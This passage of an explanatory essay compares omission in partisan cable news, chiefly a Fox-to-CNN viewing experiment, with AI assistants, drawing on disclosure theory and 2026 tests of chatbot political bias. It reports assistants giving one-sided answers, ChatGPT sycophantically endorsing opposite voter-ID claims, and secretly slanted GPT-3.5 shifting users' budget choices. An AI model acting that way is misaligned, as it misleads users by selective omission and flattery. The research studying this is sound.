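# Where the comparison between partisan news and AI assistants breaks down

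## What did the partisan news studies find, and why apply them to AI assistants?

Influence by omission means changing what someone believes by leaving out relevant facts, without saying anything false. Political scientists have studied it in American cable television, where two news channels can cover the same month and leave their audiences with different facts about it. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok also include some facts and leave out others when they answer users' questions in their own words, so people cite the television research as a warning about them. Whether the warning applies depends on what the researchers measured and how closely an assistant resembles a news channel.

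### Omission, falsehood, framing and agenda setting

Every news report leaves out almost everything, so a gap in coverage proves little by itself. An omission matters when the missing information is true, is relevant to the question and would have changed the viewer's mind. In September 2020, for example, coronavirus infection rates were much higher in the United States than in other countries. The political scientist David Broockman said Fox News, the conservative cable channel, gave its viewers essentially no information about this (Lempinen, 2022, *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*).

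Falsehood is simpler because a fact-checker can quote the sentence and refute it. For example, a presenter who says Joe Biden wants to defund the police has made a false claim if, as Skepchick's *Study* (2022) recounts, Biden has publicly said the opposite and proposed $300 million more for policing.

Framing means influencing how people judge a fact through the words, order or emphasis used to present it. News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes* (2022) gives the example of voting by mail. Fox and CNN both covered its expansion in 2020, but Fox presented it as an opportunity for fraud, while CNN's coverage was largely sympathetic.

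Agenda setting means influencing which issues people think are important by choosing which to cover. A channel that opens every evening with violent protests will lead many viewers to rank protest among the country's worst problems, even if its reporting on everything else is accurate.

Agenda setting changes how viewers rank the issues they know about, while omission changes which facts they know. The two are hard to separate in practice because giving airtime to one story leaves less for others. A channel that barely mentions the virus, for example, makes it seem less urgent and also leaves viewers ignorant of the death rate.

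Broockman, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Joshua Kalla, of Yale, coined the term "partisan coverage filtering" for an outlet's habit of selecting which facts to report according to whether they help its political side. *Study reveals Fox News viewers exposed to the truth can change their* (Pleat, 2022) quotes their definition, "selectively reporting information about selectively chosen topics". Broockman and Kalla illustrate it with an imaginary war started by a Republican president. CNN reports the cost, the dead soldiers and the civilian casualties. Fox reports how serious a threat the campaign removed and interviews civilians who welcomed the troops. Even if everything both channels report is true, their audiences learn different facts about the war and support it to different degrees.

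Filtering, in this sense, requires an outlet that is trying to help one side, but a source can also influence people by leaving out relevant facts to save space, out of caution or through ignorance. The person relying on it is then no better informed than if the motive had been political.

### The experiment with Fox News viewers

Evidence that partisan television affects politics is older than the idea of filtering. Economists compared places that had Fox News by 2000 with places that did not yet have it, and estimated that the channel's arrival had raised the Republican vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points since 1996. Yglesias points out in *What if Fox News viewers watch CNN?* that this modest effect was large enough to sway the close 2000 election. Vote totals could not show which beliefs had changed, though. There was also a standing objection that people who choose Fox are already convinced,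 so the channel has little left to change.

Broockman and Kalla set out to observe the beliefs directly. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little of CNN or MSNBC, a liberal-leaning channel. They invited these households to take a paid survey, then asked who would watch a different channel for money. Volunteers picked up to seven prime-time hours a week. The researchers told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they randomised the 763 participants by household. They offered 304 people, about 40%, $15 for every hour of CNN they watched between August 31 and September 25, 2020. The other 459 got no such offer.

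The participants closely fit the stereotype of a Fox viewer. According to Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, their average age was 54, 95% were white, 92% called themselves Republicans, and they reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week. The researchers wanted to know whether a friendly channel shields an incumbent from bad news. They could afford only one version of the experiment, and they chose Fox viewers because the president was a Republican. If the president had been a Democrat, they would have paid CNN viewers to watch Fox.

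About once a week, at random times, the researchers sent every participant a survey. To check that people in the CNN group were actually watching, their surveys included questions about the programmes they had signed up for, such as which guest had just appeared, and their payment depended on correct answers. On average, they answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly and watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

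The researchers also compared transcripts of the two channels and found wide gaps in coverage. CNN spent 21,244 words on Donald Trump's failures to protect Americans from COVID-19, compared with 2,086 on Fox. *Over 700 Fox News viewers were paid to watch CNN* (Taylor, 2022) also reports that CNN spent 10,251 words on the severity of the disease, compared with 709 on Fox, while Fox spent 15,003 words on the harm done by "extreme racial ideologies" and protests, compared with 1,712 on CNN.

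CNN's coverage also had gaps. That month Israel normalised relations with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in the Abraham Accords, a success for Trump, and Fox covered the agreement about fifteen times more than CNN did. CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) recounts that when Kalla made this point live on CNN, the host accused him of "both-sides-ism".

### What moved and what did not

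Three days after the payments stopped, 744 of the 763 participants answered a follow-up survey. Broockman and Kalla published the final version of the research in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, as *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. The widely quoted effect sizes come from their working paper of April 2022. Yglesias and Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* report these differences between the people paid to watch CNN and the people who carried on as before:

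| Belief or opinion | Difference in the CNN group |
| --- | --- |
| People suffer from long COVID | 5 points more likely to agree |
| Many other countries controlled the virus better than the US | 6 points more likely |
| Support for voting by mail | 7 points higher |
| Biden would end police funding | 6 points less likely |
| Biden's supporters are happy when police officers get shot | 10 points less likely |
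| Containing violent protesters matters more for the president than the virus | 11 points less likely |
| Under Biden, Black Lives Matter activists will shoot many more police | 13 points less likely |

These are large shifts for one month of part-time viewing, though the participants started out very conservative. After the switch, 46% of the CNN group still believed that Biden's supporters were happy about police shootings, and only 24% supported voting by mail.

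The switchers' deeper commitments, including their party identification and their attitudes to race, climate change and policing, stayed largely the same. They rated Trump about three points lower on a "feeling thermometer", a scale of warmth towards a politician, but the researchers found no effect on how they voted that November. Their trust in Biden did not rise. They also liked CNN no better than before, so any influence the channel had on them came from a source they still disliked.

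Their view of Fox did change. The surveys asked whether people agreed that "If Donald Trump did something bad, Fox News would discuss it". The CNN group disagreed more than the others by 0.20 standard deviations, a modest shift that would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to roughly its 58th percentile. Of all the results, this one bears most directly on omission because it concerns what viewers think their usual channel leaves out. Broockman and Kalla concluded from it that participants had recognised the filtering for themselves.

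The effects had "largely receded" by late November, when 727 participants answered a final survey and most had gone back to their old viewing. Broockman and Kalla think that a favourite channel continually reinforces its viewers' loyalties, so its influence returns as soon as they resume watching. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit ordinary forgetting, and a presidential election took place between the two surveys. Kalla told Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive.

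### How much of the effect was omission?

Broockman and Kalla's experiment alone can't show which difference between the channels caused the effects. A person who switches from Fox to CNN gets different topics, different wording and a different set of missing facts all at once, and also escapes any false claims Fox made. Broockman and Kalla distinguish agenda setting, framing and filtering as mechanisms, but they randomised only the channel. To isolate omission, they would have had to show two groups the same Fox broadcasts and add the missing facts for only one group.

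Omission most naturally explains the beliefs about long COVID and other countries' records, because these are matters of fact on which Fox offered little. The switchers also did better on two plain tests of knowledge. They were more likely to know that Trump had known early on that the virus was deadly, which the journalist Bob Woodward revealed during the experiment, and that Trump had not met the family of Jacob Blake, whom police in Wisconsin had shot the month before. In *Study*, a discussion thread on the debunking forum Metabunk, Mendel quotes the finding that opinions on subjects neither channel covered, such as support for democratic norms, did not change. So the switchers were probably responding to what CNN broadcast rather than drifting leftwards in general.

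The larger changes in the table, however, seem to have causes other than omission. The 11-point change was in which problem people thought deserved the president's attention, which is close to a textbook case of agenda setting. The 10- and 13-point changes were in lurid beliefs about Biden's supporters and the police. It is hard to name a fact that Fox withheld and CNN supplied that would explain them. A more plausible explanation is that people had spent fewer hours hearing Democrats linked to violence. Support for voting by mail, which rose seven points, is the standard example of framing. On this reading, the beliefs most plausibly due to omission moved by five or six points, at the low end of the range. The 13-point figure is therefore probably the wrong one to quote for the effect of omission, although the comparison is rough because the questions differ in how many people were left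 to persuade.

Two other features of the design make the results harder to interpret. The researchers never told the CNN group to stop watching Fox, so some may have recorded their usual programmes and watched them later. If so, the results understate the effect of a complete switch. Everyone in the study had also agreed in advance to watch an unfamiliar channel for money, and viewers who would refuse such an offer might learn less from the channel.

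Kalla holds that both Fox and CNN filter the news, and the transcripts support him. But Yglesias suspects that the problem is lopsided, because liberal-leaning outlets generally report news that embarrasses Democrats, such as a rise in inflation. The experiment cannot settle this because no CNN viewers were paid to watch Fox.

The study does firmly establish that committed partisans learn from a source they distrust. The 2025 version emphasizes this finding, according to the summary in Poli Sci Data's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. A month of hostile news softened opinions, although theories of motivated reasoning, which hold that people bend new information to fit what they already want to believe, had suggested it might harden them.

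### The argument from channels to assistants

The strongest case for applying this research to assistants is that even an assistant with no political agenda has to choose which facts to include. If someone asks how a president handled an epidemic, most of the relevant facts won't fit in a four-paragraph answer. The user sees only the facts the assistant included, in fluent prose with no visible gaps, and rarely looks for the rest, because they asked the assistant to save themselves that effort.

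A supporter of the analogy can take the rest of the argument from Broockman and Kalla. Their participants were an especially unpromising audience for CNN because they had heard Trump attack it for years, but watching it for under six hours a week over four weeks still changed what they believed. AI assistants ought to meet less resistance, since people choose to consult them and largely trust them. Checking an assistant's statements for accuracy would not help much, because an answer can mislead without containing a false sentence. The damage to democracy would be the same in kind, because voters cannot punish a failure or reward a success that they have never heard of.

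The supporter's best point may be that participants changed how they saw Fox. They had been watching the channel for 14 hours a week, but they became more doubtful that it would report Trump's mistakes only after a month of watching a competitor. They had not learned what Fox left out just by watching it for a long time. Someone who takes every question to a single assistant is in much the same position as the viewers who never switched.

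This argument is persuasive as an account of what could happen. It assumes that assistants leave out facts in a consistent direction, and no study of television can show whether they do. It also treats an assistant as a kind of television channel, but the two differ in three ways.

A partisan channel broadcasts one programme to an audience that has largely chosen it for its politics. Broockman said at a fact-checking festival that partisan media has power "in part because its consumers don't want to watch alternatives" (Aguiar, 2022). An AI assistant's users have not sorted themselves by party in the same way, so it might reach more persuadable people. It also writes a separate answer for each user, so two users may be missing different facts, and researchers have no common broadcast whose words they could count.

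An assistant's user can ask what an answer left out and may have the missing fact within seconds, which a Fox News viewer cannot do. But the user has to suspect a gap and care enough to ask, and the television evidence on this point is discouraging. Participants could have changed the channel for free on any evening before the experiment, and most drifted back once the payments stopped. Kalla says viewers "don't want to engage in that hard work". Typing one more question is much less work than watching an hour of a programme one dislikes, though, so the habits of television audiences may be a poor guide to how people use assistants.

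Finally, Fox News and CNN each have a stable public reputation for leaning one way, which audiences use to choose a source and to judge it. The survey item about whether Fox would discuss Trump's misdeeds made sense to participants because they already thought of Fox as partisan. Many people asked the same question about an AI assistant would have no settled reputation to go on. They might then trust its answers more than a partisan channel's, or they might regard all its answers with a vague suspicion that doesn't help them identify which facts are missing.

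## When does leaving out true facts change what people believe?

Leaving out a fact changes someone's belief only when three conditions all hold. The fact must bear on the question. It must not reach the person some other way, such as through a rival channel, a friend or a web search. And the person must not fully correct for the omission, either by giving the source's report less weight or by working out what it left out. Fox's pandemic coverage in 2020 at least partly met all three conditions, since the viewers in Broockman and Kalla's experiment had rarely watched a rival channel and became warier of Fox only once they did.

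All three conditions are matters of degree, and a small calculation gives a sense of how much each one matters.

### Ten facts about one claim

Suppose a listener starts at even odds on the claim that a governor handled a flood well. Ten facts bear on the claim, five for it and five against. Each supporting fact doubles the odds that the claim is true and each opposing fact halves them, whichever other facts the listener has heard.

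| What the listener hears | Odds | Belief in the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten facts | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Five for, three against | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Five for, none against | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| Five for, none against, but the listener knows that ten facts exist and that the source reports every favourable one | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Five doublings multiply the odds by 32, and three halvings divide them by 8, which leaves 4 to 1. The listener in the last row hears the same facts as the listener in the row above, but reasons that the source would have reported any other fact that helped its case, and so concludes that the five missing facts all count against the governor. This listener ends up with the right level of belief without knowing what the five facts are.

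In this example, leaving out facts misleads the listener when most of the omitted facts support one side. If a source reports three facts on each side and leaves out four, its listener stays at 50%.

Hearing some of the missing facts elsewhere corrects the belief less than one might expect. If the listener who heard only the five favourable facts then learns the missing ones one at a time, belief falls from 97% to 94%, 89%, 80%, 67% and finally 50%. Someone who hears one or two of them from a colleague is therefore still about 90% sure. Real facts differ in weight, though, and a single decisive one could be enough to correct the belief.

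### Why silence can count as bad news

In 1981, two economists analysed the kind of reasoning used by the listener in the last row of the table. Each showed that if the audience is sceptical enough, a source gains nothing by hiding unfavourable facts.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller who knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100. The seller may label the box or leave it blank, but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. A buyer who sees a blank box should conclude that it is empty, since a seller with even three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same logic, the buyer should read "at least six" as exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The seller's best policy is therefore to state the true number.

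Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. He may conceal any of them but may not misreport them, and he earns more when the customer buys more. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he withholds data only when this leaves the customer with an estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would justify. But a customer who understands the salesman's strategy makes estimates that are right on average. If those estimates are never too low, they can never be too high either, so concealment gains the salesman nothing. Milgrom calls the customer's attitude "extreme skepticism", because the customer assumes that anything withheld is as unfavourable as it could be.

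The result depends on some demanding assumptions:

- The audience knows what the source knows. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom acknowledges that his customer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".
- The audience knows the source's motive. Everyone understands that a seller wants a high price, so silence can only point downwards.
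- The audience can verify the facts that the source does report, or the law deters false ones.

Disclosure must also be cheap, and the audience must actually carry out the reasoning.

When the audience is unsure how much the source knows, omission can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a listener who is 50% confident in a claim hears five favourable facts from a source known to be partisan, and thinks it equally likely beforehand that the source had five facts or ten. Suppose also that each fact has a two-in-three chance of being favourable if the claim is true and a one-in-three chance if it is false, so each fact doubles or halves the odds. The listener should then be about 66% confident. Such a listener will be right on average over many questions, but if the source had ten facts this time and left out five unfavourable ones, the full evidence supports only 50%, and the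 listener's confidence is 16 points too high.

Doubt about the source's motive has the same effect. Suppose the listener knows that ten facts exist, but thinks it equally likely that the source reported only the favourable ones or picked five at random to save space. The right belief is again 66%. Suspicion can also be mistaken. If only five facts existed and all were favourable, the right belief is 97%, but a listener who wrongly assumes that five unfavourable ones were hidden stays at 50%.

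Milgrom also considers a customer who can take in only a limited number of facts, which is closer to the position of someone reading a short answer. The salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the customer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If the source in the flood example has room for three facts and reports three favourable ones, a trusting listener's belief that the governor did well rises to 89%. A sceptical listener who knows the source is partisan learns only that at least three of the ten facts were favourable. That is likely whether or not the governor did well, so this listener's belief should rise only to about 59%.

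### How people treat missing evidence in experiments

Most people are less sceptical than Milgrom's customer, even in experiments that make scepticism easy.

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (1996), Brenner, Koehler and Tversky gave 137 students short summaries of six legal disputes. Some students also read the arguments for both sides, while others read only the plaintiff's, only the defendant's, or neither. All of them then predicted how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides had voted for the plaintiff. The researchers told the one-sided readers repeatedly, in writing and aloud, that the jurors had seen more than they had.

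The reminders did not stop the bias. Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5, and those who read both predicted 11.3. When 203 students watched actors deliver the arguments on video, the corresponding averages were 12.6, 7.7 and 9.9, so the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from about 3 votes to about 5. One-sided readers were also more confident, giving narrower ranges around their predictions, but they were no more accurate. The bias was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive cases, as is often true of contested political questions.

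This study is an imperfect test of leaving out facts, because everyone read a background summary that already contained all of them, and the lawyers' arguments added none. Brenner and colleagues therefore measured how people allow for missing arguments. A missing fact may be even harder to allow for, since the reader has nothing from which to reconstruct it.

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) comes closer to testing omission itself. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average accurately. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed the remaining numbers that fell on the same side of 100 as the guess and withheld the others, except that it always showed at least three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it before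 starting.

In one round, participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so each had an expected value of 70, and the best estimate of the overall average was 110. Someone who averaged only the visible numbers would say 130. The 74 people who saw only the four selected numbers answered 119 on average. A comparison group of 38 people, who also saw a "70" in place of each hidden number, answered 110 on average.

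On average across all the rounds, people who saw the selected numbers made about half the error they would have made by ignoring the hidden numbers completely. But 60% of participants most often answered as if they had either fully corrected for the hidden numbers or completely ignored them. If people treat facts as they treat numbers, a filtered report of the governor's flood response would leave some listeners near 97% and others back at 50%, with fewer in between.

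Most of Enke's participants had the skill to correct for the hidden numbers. When Enke asked directly what the average would be if every draw were above 100, or if every draw were below 100, almost 80% answered correctly. Participants also neglected hidden numbers when the computer chose at random which ones to hide, so a misunderstanding of selective reporting can't be the whole explanation. Enke concludes that many people never thought of the unseen numbers.

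The third experiment tests the disclosure result itself. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had pairs of people play a game over 45 rounds. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or stayed silent. A receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a high one. In theory, a sender with a 5 reports it. Silence then suggests a lower number, so a sender with a 4 reports it too, and so on until only a sender with a 1 has no reason to report. A receiver who gets no report should therefore guess 1.

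In practice, senders reported high numbers and withheld low ones. This worked because many receivers guessed too high when a sender stayed silent. Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average, and the higher they expected the guesses to be, the more they withheld.

These are simplified tasks with incentives typical of student experiments, and people may be warier of a politician than of a computer showing numbers. But *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also reports strong evidence of the same neglect in a different task, an investment game where people learned from other investors' outcomes. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, presumably because skilled investors leave fewer failures for others to see.

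### What makes people notice a gap

Asking people to think about the absent side helps a good deal. In another experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked half of the participants, before they predicted the vote, to rate how strong the absent side's arguments would probably be. The gap between people who had read opposite sides fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the participants rated the absent side as only slightly weaker than the one they had read, so they had mostly failed to think about it rather than dismissed it.

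Enke got a similar result by adding one line to the screen that reminded people to pay attention to the numbers they couldn't see. The typical participant went from half of the full error to a tenth of it. The average fell less, to about a third, because some people still struggled with the logic. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, a follow-up to the secret-number game, cites several studies in which people reasoned better when the way a problem was presented led them to consider every possibility.

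The evidence on learning from experience is mixed. Enke gave one group six practice tasks and told them the right answer after each, but they neglected the hidden numbers as much as before. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, found that receivers were not sceptical enough specifically when they lacked repeated feedback. Their game was simpler and much longer, which may explain the difference. Either way, people who read news or talk with an assistant are rarely told later what they should have believed.

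People also neglected the hidden numbers more when Enke made the arithmetic harder without making those numbers any harder to infer. People who consult an assistant in the middle of other work might be distracted in the same way, though Enke's experiment involved only arithmetic.

### How well the assumptions fit channels and assistants

A news channel with a known leaning satisfies the assumption about motive fairly well. A viewer who knows that Fox favours Republicans knows which way to correct when Fox is silent about a Republican president. The assumption about knowledge holds only partly. A national newsroom can hardly have missed a story that all its competitors are covering, so a viewer who has heard the story can rule out ignorance. But a viewer who hasn't heard it doesn't notice that anything is missing, unlike Grossman's buyer, who can at least see the size of the box. As for verification,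 viewers can check most of what a channel reports, though few do, and the law does not punish most political falsehoods the way it punishes a false label.

Fox played down Trump's failures on the virus, which would have gained it nothing if the disclosure result fully described cable news. Its viewers may not have been sceptical enough. Another explanation is that Fox makes its money from loyal viewers, who do not think less of it for staying silent the way a buyer thinks less of an unlabelled box. Both explanations could be true, and Broockman and Kalla's data cannot distinguish between them.

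The assumptions fit an assistant less well. Its user can guess that the company behind it wants customers and dislikes scandal, but cannot tell from those motives which side of a political question will have facts left out. The user also cannot easily tell a slanted omission from an innocent one. It is just as hard to judge what the assistant knows, because it has learned from far more text than any newsroom could read, yet may lack last week's news or leave out something it could have produced in answer to a different question. Assistants also make errors in the facts they do give, so a careful user may concentrate on checking those and give little thought to what is missing.

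At best, the user is like the listener who reasons perfectly and still ends at 66%. The user is probably worse off than that. Enke's participants knew the exact rule by which the computer hid numbers, and many still ignored the hidden numbers. An assistant's users have no such rule. A warning that the assistant leans one way can give them part of it, and there is some evidence that such warnings change how people treat an assistant.

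The most relevant row of the table for an assistant may be the one with five facts for and three against. A report with no facts against makes readers suspicious. An answer that includes three objections looks balanced, so its reader has little reason to think two more were left out, and ends up 80% sure of a claim when all the facts would justify only 50%.

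## Do assistants leave out one side, and does it move opinions?

The television studies could not show whether assistants consistently leave out facts that favor one side, so journalists and researchers have had to test assistants directly. These tests mostly measure missing arguments, which are easier to score than missing facts.

### How often answers give only one side

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put a list of political questions to the AI models behind six assistants. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, explains that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written the questions to resemble what people might ask a chatbot. They covered subjects such as the death penalty, the electoral college and taxes on the wealthy. A reporter read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.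 Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the shares for every model:

| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google (Gemini) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

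These shares are consistent with a list of 30 questions. If there were 30 questions, each would account for about three percentage points, and the gap between Claude and Grok in the first column would be a single answer.

The *Post* told the models to use no more than 30 words, which is about two sentences. Any writer would have to leave things out at that length, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. But Gemini included both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit. The limit also doesn't explain why OpenAI's model dropped the right's case roughly 24 times as often as the left's. If lack of room were the only cause, the model should have dropped each side about equally often.

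The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. The *Post* reached the models through an API, the connection software developers use, and left personalization off. A company's own app adds instructions that guide the answers, so its users may see different ones. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce the one-sided answers from Gemini.

The scoring rested on one reporter's judgement. To check it, the *Post* asked every question five times and had an AI model sort the answers. The model agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases. This is good evidence that the scoring was consistent, but it can't show that the categories were the right ones. For example, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour when asked whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. Its answer was scored as balanced and the others as one-sided,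 and many readers would disagree with that.

The scores also mix omission with open advocacy. When asked about *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that loosened restrictions on corporate spending in elections, OpenAI's model answered that the decision should be overturned. That answer leaves out the case for the ruling, but readers can see that it takes a side. The 80% figure therefore overstates how often the model leaves out one side in an answer that looks neutral. It could also miss some omissions, because an answer can mention both sides and still leave out the strongest facts for one of them.

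An assistant's overall lean can be a poor guide to what any one answer leaves out. In Grok's row, the left-only and right-only answers nearly cancel, yet 73% of its answers gave just one side, compared with 43% of Claude's. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, which compared 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters. Many models that looked moderate on average took strong positions that offset each other. Mistral Nemo was strongly liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on gun control and the police. A user who had heard that such a model was "moderate" would not know which way to correct a particular answer.

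### A larger test of news questions

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published a much bigger study in May 2026. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, the company gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy and other news, and collected 12,542 responses. Former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and other experts from both parties helped define a good answer. Forum AI then adjusted a set of AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time, and used them to grade the responses.

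In the headline result, 90% of answers about elections failed in some way. That figure is a poor measure of omission, because an answer could fail for giving a wrong date or citing a foreign state-controlled outlet. The neutrality check is more relevant, and almost a quarter of all responses failed it. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's 5 times. Grok's leaned right 4 times as often as left.

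Random mistakes by the judges could explain some of the failures, but they would not produce a 16-to-1 lean. A shared slant in the judging could produce one, so it is important that outsiders can check the work. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the startup graded the answers with its own AI model, and quotes Anthropic asking to review the underlying data.

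ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each leaned the same way in both tests, but Grok leaned slightly left in the *Post*'s test and clearly right in Forum AI's. The *Post* asked about long-standing policy debates and counted whose arguments appeared. Forum AI asked about the news and judged the whole answer, including loaded claims, so an answer could be marked down even if it left nothing out. Forum AI marked Grok down, for instance, for attributing the shortage of women in technology mostly to differences in interests and "cognitive profiles" between the sexes.

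Some failures had even less to do with omission. Forum AI ran a small paired-prompt test, which gives a model matching requests about opposite political sides. The two statements were that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. Claude and Gemini handled both evenly. Grok took the right-wing position both times, while ChatGPT endorsed whichever statement it received. ChatGPT's behaviour is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, and it would push users with opposing views in opposite directions.

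States United's *AI and Elections*, a study from before the 2026 midterms, comes closer to measuring missing information. It found that ChatGPT and Google AI were becoming more accurate but still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions. A check for false statements would record only the improvement. But the study tested how well the platforms served people trying to vote, and incomplete voting instructions don't necessarily help either party.

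All this evidence dates quickly, because a company can change how its assistant handles political questions with each new release. The *Post* tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The results are best read as evidence that one-sided answers were common in mid-2026 and differed greatly between companies.

### Do slanted answers change opinions?

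An experiment by a team from Yale and Rutgers is the most useful one here, because it tested ordinary AI text that nobody had designed to persuade. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, a preregistered study, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read short summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of student protests in 1968 that led to the first ethnic studies departments. They randomly assigned each reader to one of four versions: text from Wikipedia, a default summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o, a GPT-4o summary with a deliberately liberal slant, or one with a deliberately conservative slant.

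Readers then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Version | Average opinion |
| --- | --- |
| Conservative GPT-4o summary | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| Default GPT-4o summary | 3.57 |
| Liberal GPT-4o summary | 3.67 |

The default summaries moved the average by 0.1 points, as if one reader in ten had moved a full point and the others had not moved at all. That shift is 0.14 standard deviations, enough to take a person from the middle of the Wikipedia group to about its 56th percentile. The liberal summaries had twice that effect.

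The result for the default summaries is less certain than the average suggests. When the researchers analyzed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, they found no significant effect in any group. The groups may have been too small to detect a shift of 0.1, but a further analysis found moderate support for no effect within them. The liberal summaries shifted opinions by similar amounts in all three groups, while the conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives.

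The choice of events probably contributed to the effect too. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that the team had picked little-known events, and that famous ones such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect.

The four averages can't show how much of the shift came from omission, because each reader got a whole text with its own selection of facts and its own wording. The researchers call the difference between the versions framing, and Dolan describes it as a change of framing, tone and emphasis. They kept all the AI summaries factually accurate, so falsehood doesn't explain the shift, but accurate summaries can still differ in which facts they include. Wikipedia's editors also choose what to include, so the 0.1 compares one selection with another and doesn't measure how far either was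 from a complete account.

### When people can talk to the model

People do more with assistants than read summaries. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans chat freely with a version of GPT-3.5 that they had secretly instructed to lean left, lean right or stay neutral. In one task, participants learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than a standard marriage. In the other, they played a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services.

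Opinions on the obscure subjects generally moved towards the model's side, including among people from the other party. There were exceptions where people had little room to move in that direction. For example, Republicans who talked to the conservative model about a conservative cause changed their opinions no more than those who talked to the neutral one.

Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. These are large changes for conversations that typically lasted about five messages.

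Fisher and colleagues also examined how the slanted models shifted opinions. They found no significant difference in persuasion techniques, with all three versions using methods such as appeals to values and authority. The versions differed in which aspects of the problem they stressed. The conservative model's responses emphasized safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal model's emphasized equity and vulnerable residents. Stressing some considerations leaves less room for others, so this resembles selection more than a change of tone. Still, most of what the researchers quote is values language, which could explain the effect without any missing facts. Almost half of the participants also asked the model outright how it would divide the money, so part of the effect came from direct advice.

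Just over half of the people who used a slanted model recognised the slant, and their opinions shifted about as much as those of the people who didn't. The sample was too small to rule out that recognising the slant reduces the shift a little.

Aldahoul and colleagues came closer to testing everyday use by choosing models for the views they already expressed. They asked 1,500 people for their opinions on four policies. For each policy, they randomly chose whether each person would first chat with a model that took an extreme position on that topic. People asked for information in two-thirds of their messages and for the model's opinion in only 3.5%. Those who had chatted were nonetheless 5 percentage points more likely to give the same answer as the model. The effect was larger on immigration (7 points) and the police (8 points), even though most Americans already have opinions on both.

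The comparison group in that experiment had no chat and typically spent about 16 seconds on a question. So the 5 points include any change that reading a fair account for the same few minutes would have caused. Someone who changes their mind because they learned a relevant fact from a model hasn't necessarily been misled.

Researchers have also measured the effects of AI systems used to persuade people. The largest of these projects, described in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), involved nearly 77,000 people in the UK. A system that argues for a position differs from one that answers a question and leaves something out, although the project's results are often cited as evidence about biased assistants.

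### Learning as much as from a web search

The main reassuring evidence comes from a UK AI Security Institute study, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 1,147 people in the UK rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either an assistant (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

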